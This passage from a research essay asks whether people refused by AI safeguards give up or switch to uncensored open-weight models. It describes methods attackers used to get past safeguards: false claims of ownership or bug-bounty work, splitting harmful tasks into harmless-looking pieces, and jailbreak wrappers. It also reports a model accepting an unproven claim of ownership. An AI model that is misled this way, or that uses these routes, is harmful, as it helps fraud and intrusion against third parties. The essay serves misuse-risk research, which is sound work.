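These percentages are a poor basis for predicting what AI misusers will do. Nearly half of the tests looked for crime moving to another place, and distance discourages offenders, who prefer areas they know. A user blocked by one chatbot can try another without travelling. Changing models is closer to changing methods, but only 49 tests looked for a change of method, and 22% of those found displacement. Evaluators can also miss displacement when offenders move to crimes that are hard to detect, and the Center gives internet fraud as an example.

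*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of an offence that make it suit a particular offender, such as the skill it takes and the reward it offers. *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of earlier studies, reports that offenders are most likely to switch when the alternative is familiar or shares these properties with the original crime.

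By this standard, two chatbots are very close substitutes, because the user can type the same request into either and needs no new skill. A hacking forum is a more distant substitute, since the user has to find it, win some trust there and judge which advice to believe. Misuse should therefore move more easily from one model to another than from AI to other tools.

The offender's motive also matters. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people with a drug addiction to keep offending, and opportunists to stop. After the police closed streets and increased patrols in one part of London, many women gave up street prostitution because they had never been committed to it. Of the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed for a 1984 book, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary.

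People motivated by money do not always switch, however. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes. Even highly motivated offenders need time to learn a new method, so blocking one method can delay harm even if they switch.

### How opioids compare with AI

OxyContin was unusually hard to protect from misuse without pushing users to other drugs, because many users were dependent on opioids and other companies still sold crushable pills. AI resembles OxyContin in some ways, and not all of the differences make displacement less likely for AI.

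Demand for a particular AI model is weaker than demand for an opioid. People who stop taking opioids may suffer withdrawal, and very few of the OxyContin users in Cicero and Ellis's survey had stopped misusing drugs. A chatbot's refusal causes no physical withdrawal, and someone who asked out of curiosity or anger may drop the idea. A fraudster wants the money rather than the model, and can still look for it elsewhere. But the fraudster can also carry on without AI, perhaps more slowly, whereas an opioid user cannot replace opioids with extra work.

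Switching is much easier with AI. An OxyContin user who moved to heroin had to find a dealer, risk arrest and often learn to inject. An open-weight model is legal to download and usually free. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper about defending open-weight models, uncensored versions appear within days of almost every popular release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open-weight models take considerable resources and expertise to run and adapt, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. But one skilled person can remove them and share the resulting model with many others, who then don't have to do it themselves.

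A poor-quality substitute raises hB for opioids but lowers it for AI misuse. Opioid users mainly harm themselves, and heroin of unknown strength is more dangerous than a pill with a known dose. AI misusers mostly harm other people, and a weak model that writes faulty code or gives wrong answers makes their attempts more likely to fail. This is the most hopeful difference between the two cases, but it lasts only while the substitutes remain clearly weaker. The loss of monitoring, however, raises hB.

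After Purdue withdrew its old pill, patients and users consumed the remaining stock. The developer of a hosted model can retire an old version even faster, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model never run out. Misuse continued after Purdue's change because people could switch to other companies' drugs, and users blocked by a hosted model can likewise switch to other developers' models.

The best argument for safeguards in both cases is their effect on newcomers. The new pill's clearest benefit was among young people who had not yet started on OxyContin, perhaps because they had no habit to maintain and no dealer to call. Someone who first thinks of misusing AI is also likely to start with a well-known hosted model, and an immediate refusal may be enough to stop them. But they can find a substitute with a web search, which is easier than finding heroin was for a teenager in 2010.

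These conditions suggest that casual misusers blocked by AI safeguards will be more likely to give up than OxyContin users were when the drug was reformulated, while skilled misusers will switch more easily than those users could. Total harm then depends on how much of the harm skilled misusers cause and how good their substitutes are.

### Counting the people who give up

Some developers plan to use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to justify releasing a powerful model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary hosted assistant. They considered a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

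The developer first pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long each member takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It adds time for account bans, which a separate team estimates by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then estimate how much time novices would be willing to invest. The annual risk is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

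Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *f*(*t*) describes how many novices would invest time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The integral adds up the chances of success across all novices.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by adding delay. If a novice sends *Q* requests per week, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks without safeguards. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent on evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) weeks later.

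As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an attempt succeeds only if someone spends at least ten weeks on it. Of 100 novices, 30 are willing to spend ten weeks, so 30 succeed. If safeguards add eight weeks and only 10 novices are willing to spend 18, the other 20 give up too early and the number of successes falls by two-thirds. Safeguards that can be broken still prevent most of the misuse if breaking them takes longer than most people are willing to spend.

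The final step is to subtract the risk in a world where the developer had not released the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the difference "uplift", and the developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a chosen threshold. (Their printed equation for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This appears to be a misprint, because they define a separate curve for that world.)

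The calculation does not account for novices who switch to another model. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts and assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They mention other AI models only as one of the resources the red team may use. In the example, the 20 novices who would not spend 18 weeks count as failures, even if some would have switched to an uncensored model in the third week and succeeded there.

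A developer that wants to know how much risk its own assistant adds is right to exclude people who would have succeeded with another model anyway. But if the experts count existing open-weight models as part of the world without the assistant, the developer subtracts the harm those models make possible. It could then find an uplift close to zero whether the people it blocked gave up or succeeded elsewhere, even though total misuse would be very different in the two cases.

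To estimate total misuse, the developer would also need to know how likely a blocked novice is to switch and how likely the novice is to succeed on the substitute. These correspond to *x* and hB in the break-even account. A developer can measure its own safeguards by paying people to attack them, but paid attacks don't show when a real misuser would leave, because the attackers are paid to break that one assistant.

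The safety case also leaves out skilled misusers, who did most of the harm in the example of 900 and 100. It relies on a separate claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. Leaving out experts is defensible for a danger they could already cause without AI, but much less so for cybercrime, where a good tool may make an experienced attacker faster.

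Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they deliberately leave out measures that make society more resilient. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar aim for safeguards, to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing", but also proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences. In the formula, better defences would lower *D* or *p*(*t*) both for people who have switched models and for those who have stayed, while the time a safeguard adds affects only people who keep trying to get past it.

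## Do people who misuse AI switch models when they are refused?

Some people switch models when they are refused, but in the attackers' records that researchers have recovered so far, most talked the model into helping and had no need to switch. Only a few cases of switching are well documented, though some of those attempts succeeded. Criminals have also become more interested in open-weight models as developers have tightened the safeguards on hosted ones. There is much less evidence about people who gave up.

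### Attackers' own logs

In the clearest case, documented in prompt logs that Talos recovered, a Spanish-speaking actor failed to persuade one model to bypass its safeguards and switched to an uncensored one. The actor then broke into working applications, copied several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records and prepared a withdrawal. The actor also rebuilt one victim's app under a new name, with a control panel for running it.

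Talos describes about ten operations at length, and a refusal led to a switch of models in only one of them. Many of the other actors told the model that they owned the system they were attacking, or that the work was for a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some split a harmful job into pieces that each looked innocent.

One actor was building a system to send real emails to millions of old addresses and record which ones still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the plan was close to phishing. The actor then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the actor's own website. The model accepted the claim without proof and supplied an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted it.

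Switching is rare in these logs partly because the safeguards were weak. Someone who can get past a refusal with one false claim of permission has little reason to learn how to run another model. If developers begin to verify these claims, more misusers will have to choose between giving up and going elsewhere. The share who switch could then rise even if misusers are no more determined.

A model can also refuse some requests in a project and help with others. A Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator asked a model to run an attack program against a working website and, separately, to build a form for stealing login details. The model declined both. In other sessions, it accepted the operator's claim to own a site or server and helped with password attacks. Because so many requests succeeded, the operator had little reason to look for a second model.

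These logs can't show how often people switch models after a refusal, because Talos does not report how many actors it studied and chose its examples to show a range of behaviour. The logs also come mainly from tools that connect to hosted models, so they are less likely to include people who ran an uncensored model from the start, perhaps because they expected a refusal.

### Propaganda campaigns

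A switch outside hacking became public in February 2026. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), a user asked ChatGPT to help refine a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that included hostile social media comments and complaints to politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the user came back to update a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI's researchers thought the campaign had probably used Chinese models running on local machines, and they traced hashtags from the report to real posts on X and two other sites.

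OpenAI learned of the switch only because the user returned. The evidence is weaker than in the Talos case because OpenAI had to infer which models the campaign used, and people could have written some of the material themselves.

Many operations use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The same report says OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing and malware and had asked ChatGPT how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says more generally that attackers may use different models at different stages.

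Switching is harder to count when a refusal moves only one step of an operation to another model. The account stays active on the first model and sends requests that look harmless, so the user's behaviour would seem to the provider to have improved.

Some operations have an even simpler substitute, which is to copy existing text. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts promoting a fake Israeli think tank. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the operators were in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its services, and had used VPNs to disguise their location. They wrote social media posts with ChatGPT, but of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, they had copied 34 from real academics. There is no sign that a refusal led them to copy, but refusing to write the articles would have achieved little, because they could fill the website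 without ChatGPT.

### Sexual images

The trade in fake nude images of real people offers some evidence of how much safeguards deter misuse. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) quote a seller who charged $1 for one image or $75 for 90 in spring 2023. They reason that if people were paying for these images, safeguards on ordinary tools must have made them hard for an unskilled person to produce. But the buyers had still found a substitute, so the trade is also evidence of displacement.

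Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. A rising price could mean that unprotected tools had become harder to use or that more people wanted the images, so researchers would also need to know the number of sales.

In early 2026, the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into X, let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions, which was roughly the reverse of adding a safeguard. The resulting misuse led to calls to ban the platform. The public reaction suggests that Grok added a good deal of new misuse, by people whom the effort of using other tools had previously put off, rather than mostly drawing existing misuse away from those tools. This is only suggestive, because Hughes and colleagues did not count the images people made with other tools before and after.

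Committed offenders are harder to deter. Hughes and colleagues cite Anglia Ruskin University research that found that communities sharing child sexual abuse imagery retrain models themselves, partly to get around restrictions. A safeguard on a hosted product does little to stop people who already retrain their own models.

### What criminals discuss on forums

Forum posts cover far more people than recovered logs do, although people often discuss tools they never use. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 discussion threads that mentioned AI, from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely and later added threads up to July 2026.

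At first, many forum users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime. From 2024 they talked more about getting around the safeguards of mainstream models. By the end of that year they complained that working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Discussion then shifted towards open-weight models that run offline, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model. Users found these models slower and less useful, and running them required expensive hardware.

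Displacement would produce this sequence, with interest moving to the substitute as safeguards improved. But open-weight models improved during the same period, and some users may have moved for that reason.

The security company ReliaQuest (2026) found a similar shift towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. One forum user complained that GPT models had been "unusable for a long time now". Others valued local models because they were private and no company could cut them off in the middle of a job. ReliaQuest gives no count of posts, so it is unclear how common these views are.

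For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security firm BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums. More than 77% were about getting around restrictions on public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack. Posts about getting around restrictions surged in December 2025 and January 2026, after several developers had released major new models. Criminals seem to have wanted the newest models enough to keep trying to get around their safeguards, even though uncensored models were available.

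*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study of uncensored models, reports a much smaller number. The researchers searched three forums for the names of known uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings. After filtering and checking, they found that only 32 actually involved such models. BI.ZONE's 22% is a share of posts already about AI, so the two results do not conflict. Neither measures the share of criminals who use uncensored models, and someone can download a free model without posting or advertising anything.

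Security companies have a reason to make criminal use of AI look serious. ReliaQuest's announcement of its findings ends by describing its own product, and BI.ZONE's article also recommends a product. Hughes and colleagues, who are university researchers, warn that companies can present small experiments as a major trend. But the researchers' own data point to the same shift in discussion, which makes the shift more believable.

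How far actual use has shifted is less clear. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take considerable expertise and computing power. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users began adopting Claude in large numbers in January 2026, mostly for ordinary programming. A criminal who needs a website or a database can ask for it without mentioning the crime, so the request often contains nothing that would trigger a safeguard.

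### The market in model access

People who can't get past a safeguard can pay for access. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market that includes stolen accounts, adapted open-weight models and "wrappers", which pass a customer's requests to an existing model along with instructions meant to defeat its safeguards. The best-known brand, WormGPT, closed in August 2023, but other sellers still use the name. Rapid7 found that the copies share no code with the original and are often wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral. ReliaQuest reported that one copy cost $15 or $50 a month.

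BI.ZONE found "uncensored" models available free or for between $6 and $990 a month. About 30% were public models with a bypass already built in, and the rest were retrained open-source models. Some people who think they have switched to an uncensored model are therefore still sending requests to a hosted one. That model's provider may be able to detect this traffic and close the seller's account, which would cut off all of the seller's customers.

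Criminals also want the accounts that developers reserve for vetted security professionals. In a thread that ReliaQuest read, one user argued that these were the only stable option, because even the smartest model is useless to a criminal who can't bypass its restrictions. Another claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. A seller advertised them at $140 and raised the price in stages to $600, citing high demand. If the sales were real, the prices suggest that the safeguards on ordinary accounts were taking up criminals' time or money. But ReliaQuest could not verify the sales, and Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in 2026 in scams offering access to Claude.

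Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that new sellers of access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok quickly attracted interest. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more criminals offering to hire specialists who can make AI tools work for them. Misusers with enough money do not need the skill to get around a safeguard or set up a substitute.

Some of this trade serves people a provider has already banned. Forum users ask for help evading bans on AI accounts, much as they used to for social media accounts. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues also found more discussion of phone farms, which are collections of mobile phones that let one operator look like many users. This evidence and the Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT show that some banned users come back, but they don't establish how many do.

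### Misuse that stays on a guarded service

Many serious misusers keep trying hosted models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned from Claude for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 54 had used it to move through a network they had already broken into, which was the strongest marker of a high-risk actor.

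About 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs programs for the user. They may therefore have been attracted partly by a finished product that works well, and anyone who switches to a downloaded model may have to find or build a similar tool.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They believe misusers are attempting more dangerous things, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Some of it could also have come from casual misusers giving up or moving to other models, which would raise the share even if the number of dangerous users stayed the same.

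The study can't separate these explanations because it covers only activity on Anthropic's services. Its sample of banned users is also not representative, since Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The study does show that a safeguarded model can remain attractive to people planning serious attacks.

### People who give up

Beginners often asked for free access to "dark AI" tools, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these beginners learned or built anything useful with them. Some probably lost interest in crime, and others probably went back to the ready-made scripts that most cybercriminals already used. Those who returned to scripts continued their attacks without AI, although they may have done no more harm than if AI had never been available.

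Researchers can also easily mistake a model's poor performance for the effect of a safeguard. BI.ZONE found that code from a jailbroken model usually contained errors and did not run. None of the popular uncensored models it tested produced a complete working tool. A beginner who gives up at this point does so because the model's output was poor, and might have continued with a better model, with or without safeguards.

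Someone who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to write about it on a criminal forum, so forums and recovered logs probably understate how many people stop there, especially among casual misusers.

### A rough division

BI.ZONE found about 3.5 posts about getting around safeguards for every post about uncensored models, which is a starting point for a rough estimate. The table shows how the estimate changes with the share of people who give up after a block, assuming for illustration that the rest split between these two approaches in the same ratio.

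| Give up | Get around the safeguard | Switch models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 50% | 39% | 11% |
| 80% | 16% | 4% |

For experienced cybercriminals, the top row is probably closest, because Talos describes so few who stopped when a model refused. The lower rows are more plausible for people acting on curiosity or anger, but that is a judgement about their motives, not based on a count. The most important missing figure is the number of people who give up for each one who switches, because the break-even point depends on it and it ranges from 0.5 in the top row to 18 in the bottom row.

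The ratio of 3.5 is also doubtful, because counting posts may make switching look rarer than it is. When a way around safeguards stops working after a week, people post again to find a new one, while someone who has downloaded an uncensored model can use it for months without asking for help. As safeguards improve, fewer people will get around them, so more will have to give up or switch.

### How a study could measure displacement

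Researchers could adapt the method that Alpert and colleagues used for OxyContin, comparing places that had relied on a product to different degrees before it changed. They would need a date on which one developer suddenly tightened its safeguards against a particular kind of misuse, such as writing scam messages. They would also need to know how much scammers in each country had relied on that model beforehand. The basic equation would be:

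scam losses per 100,000 people = country level + month level + (monthly coefficient × earlier reliance on the model) + error

The country and month levels serve the same purpose as the state and year levels in the OxyContin model. If the safeguard reduced total harm, the coefficient should become negative after the change, because losses would fall most where scammers had relied most on the AI model. If the coefficient stayed near zero while misuse of the AI model fell sharply, the scammers had probably moved to other tools.

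The researchers would then repeat the analysis with two other outcomes, scam attempts with the tightened model and scam attempts with other tools. Suppose for every ten percentage points of earlier reliance, monthly attempts per 100,000 people fell by 8 with the tightened model and rose by 6 with other tools. Displacement would be 6 divided by 8, or 75%, and the other 25% of the attempts would have ended. Losses could still stay the same if the scammers who moved became more successful.

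Zhang and Guth's criticism of the OxyContin research applies here too. In places where people misuse one model heavily, they probably misuse others heavily too, so the researchers would have to measure earlier reliance on each model separately. Otherwise they might credit one developer's safeguard with a change that another developer's safeguard caused.

The timing of a safeguard change can also make its effect hard to isolate. A developer may tighten its safeguards because misuse is already rising, or on the day it releases a more capable model. The researchers would have to check that high-reliance and low-reliance countries had followed similar trends before the change, and ideally repeat the study for several changes at different developers. A developer could also introduce a safeguard country by country in random order. That would give a cleaner comparison, but it would knowingly leave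 some countries with weaker protection for a while, which is hard to justify for the most serious harms.

A study that uses countries where a service is unavailable as its comparison group may underestimate the effect of a new safeguard. The comparison works only if the safeguard does not affect people in those countries, but the Russian operators behind the fake think tank used ChatGPT anyway. If many others do the same, the safeguard will affect the comparison group too.

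No single organisation holds all the data needed to tell whether refused users switch models. Developers know when they changed their safeguards and how many requests they refused in each country. Companies that host open-weight models can count downloads and see the requests sent to copies on their own servers, but they can't see how people use the copies they download. Banks and police record fraud losses but usually don't know whether the criminal used AI. Prices on criminal forums could help, because a jump in the price of uncensored services just after a safeguard changed would suggest that blocked users were looking for them.

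Researchers could also follow individuals. Computers that police seize may hold records of people using both hosted and local models, including criminals who had not left their files exposed. Developers could compare identifying details of banned accounts to see how many people reappear with another provider, though this would sacrifice some privacy. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing forum members, much as Cicero and Ellis asked OxyContin users what they had done after the pill's formulation changed. A developer could reach people who stopped after one refusal by surveying users soon after they are refused, though many would not reply and some would lie.

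## How far behind are the open-weight substitutes?

In 2026 the best open-weight models have usually matched closed models from about four to seven months earlier. Someone who switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one therefore loses some capability, but how much depends on the task and on the person's equipment and skill.

### How researchers measure the lag

Capability lag is a difference between two dates. Researchers give many models the same tests, take the open-weight model's score, and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

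lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), applies this method to an index that combines several hard benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Despite this short lag, GLM-5.2 was well below the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

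The size of the gap also depends on how fast models are improving, because the same lag in months covers a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

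The lag used to be longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, and the first strong open-weight model of that type followed four months later. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so it is not clear that the lag is still shrinking.

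### Why the lag differs by task

The most detailed measurements concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

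AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. Breaking through one network of about 20 machines takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when new.

AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 failed because it lacked the skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

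CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It judged the model about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, and about as capable overall as one from December 2025. Epoch AI found the opposite, a longer lag in hacking than overall. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's separate hacking index to assess GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

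| Measured by | Type of task | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average of the leading models in 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
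| Epoch AI | Working out furniture assembly from photos | Leading models | about 7 months |

These organisations used different tests and often different models, so the table doesn't show whether open-weight models are generally further behind in hacking than in other work. It suggests that a single figure for the lag can be wrong by several months for any particular task. AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

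A test can also hide the gap between two models when both score close to the maximum. Epoch AI explains that this happened with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks, but the difference became clear only after researchers released harder tests.

### How GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos

Both of those closed models made unusually large advances in hacking, and in July AISI did not know whether open-weight developers could match them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training. That training included practice at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly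 as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai achieved the gain within about two months. It held back the weights for two weeks for safety checks.

According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, on a test of finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%). It scored much lower on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Nobody outside the company had verified these results at the time.

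Anthropic published its own tests in late September. It had released Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such a model is now available without meaningful safeguards.

Anthropic tested the models on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs a web page's code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview produced 56, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware. On a harder internal test, in which a model had to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek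 V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

The success rates on Chrome were 12% and 14%, a difference that could be chance. The harder test separates the two models even less well. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks, so if Mythos Preview attempted the same number, it succeeded on only two more. These results are consistent with the two models being equally good, but also with a sizeable lead for Mythos Preview. Comparing them with the models that scored zero is more informative, since GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed every task in the harder test.

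Anthropic's and Z.ai's results are consistent because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, while Z.ai compared it with the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 may have caught up with a model from April and still be well behind the best closed model of August.

A July test of Kimi K3, announced in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), had given a more reassuring picture of open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. That article suggested that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. Anthropic's results support this view for Kimi K3 but not for GLM-5.3.

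Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its tests alone would be weak evidence, but other organisations have since examined GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment, published on 17 September, in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

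In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which would suggest a lag of about eight months. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in an evaluation published on 30 October, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

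These results show that GLM-5.3 is almost certainly a large advance for open-weight models, but they don't establish that it equals Mythos Preview. If Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model would be level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic tested one narrow skill that Z.ai may have emphasised in training, while Epoch's index covers several skills.

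Irregular also found a reason to doubt some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in published software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code it remembered from training. It could compare the altered program with the original, but this would not help an attacker find a flaw that had always been there. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorised code may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the lag between them.

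### What it takes to run a substitute

AISI and Anthropic tested these models with skilled staff and enough computing power. Someone whose request a hosted model has refused may have neither.

The full GLM-5.3 does not fit on a home computer. At one byte for each of its 700 billion parameters, the weights alone take up about 700 gigabytes of memory. (Tom's Hardware gives 306 gigabytes, which seems too low.) Tom's Hardware suggests a cluster of eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

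AISI estimated that a simulated attack using the same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices. A commercial service is cheaper because it divides each machine among many customers, whereas Tom's Hardware assumed one person renting all eight chips. In a long attack, much of the text a model processes is input, which takes much less time to process than output takes to generate. The $8,422 figure is therefore probably too high for a real attack, but someone who chooses the cheaper service sends every request to a company that could record it.

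A misuser can work privately and cheaply by running a smaller model at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best closed models within a year. For this misuser, the relevant lag may be closer to a year than to four months.

A substitute may also be slower. In a timed test by Z.ai, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247 in the same times. Speed matters most when the attacker has a deadline. For example, software developers sometimes publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to find the flaw from the repair and exploit it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

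The user also needs a replacement for software like Claude Code, which lets a model run programs and see the results. AISI did not tune its software for open-weight models, and thinks its setup slightly understated what they can do as a result. A beginner's setup would probably reduce their performance much more.

Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from two known flaws. Kumari reports that the work cost $20.40 and took the model eight hours, but needed only 20 minutes of human attention. That attention came from specialists who could choose suitable flaws and recognise when the model had gone wrong.

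Skill may matter less than this suggests. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited his résumé on a computer he was using for attacks, and he often gave only vague instructions and left the models to fill in the rest. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. That is plausible, but it is Uren's judgement, not a test result.

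Most of these obstacles hinder a novice much more than an organised group. A group needs only one member who can set up the model and connect it to the right software, and everyone else can then use it. Thirty dollars an hour is a small expense for people who extort money from companies. They can also pay for many attempts and keep the few that work. The slower pace still affects them, although they can rent more machines and attack several targets at once.

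For an organised crime group, running the model privately may be worth some loss of capability. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds organised crime back, and that it has more to gain from private AI that helps with many tasks. On this view, a model somewhat less capable than the best would still let a few people manage several break-ins at once.

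### Whether a few months are worth having

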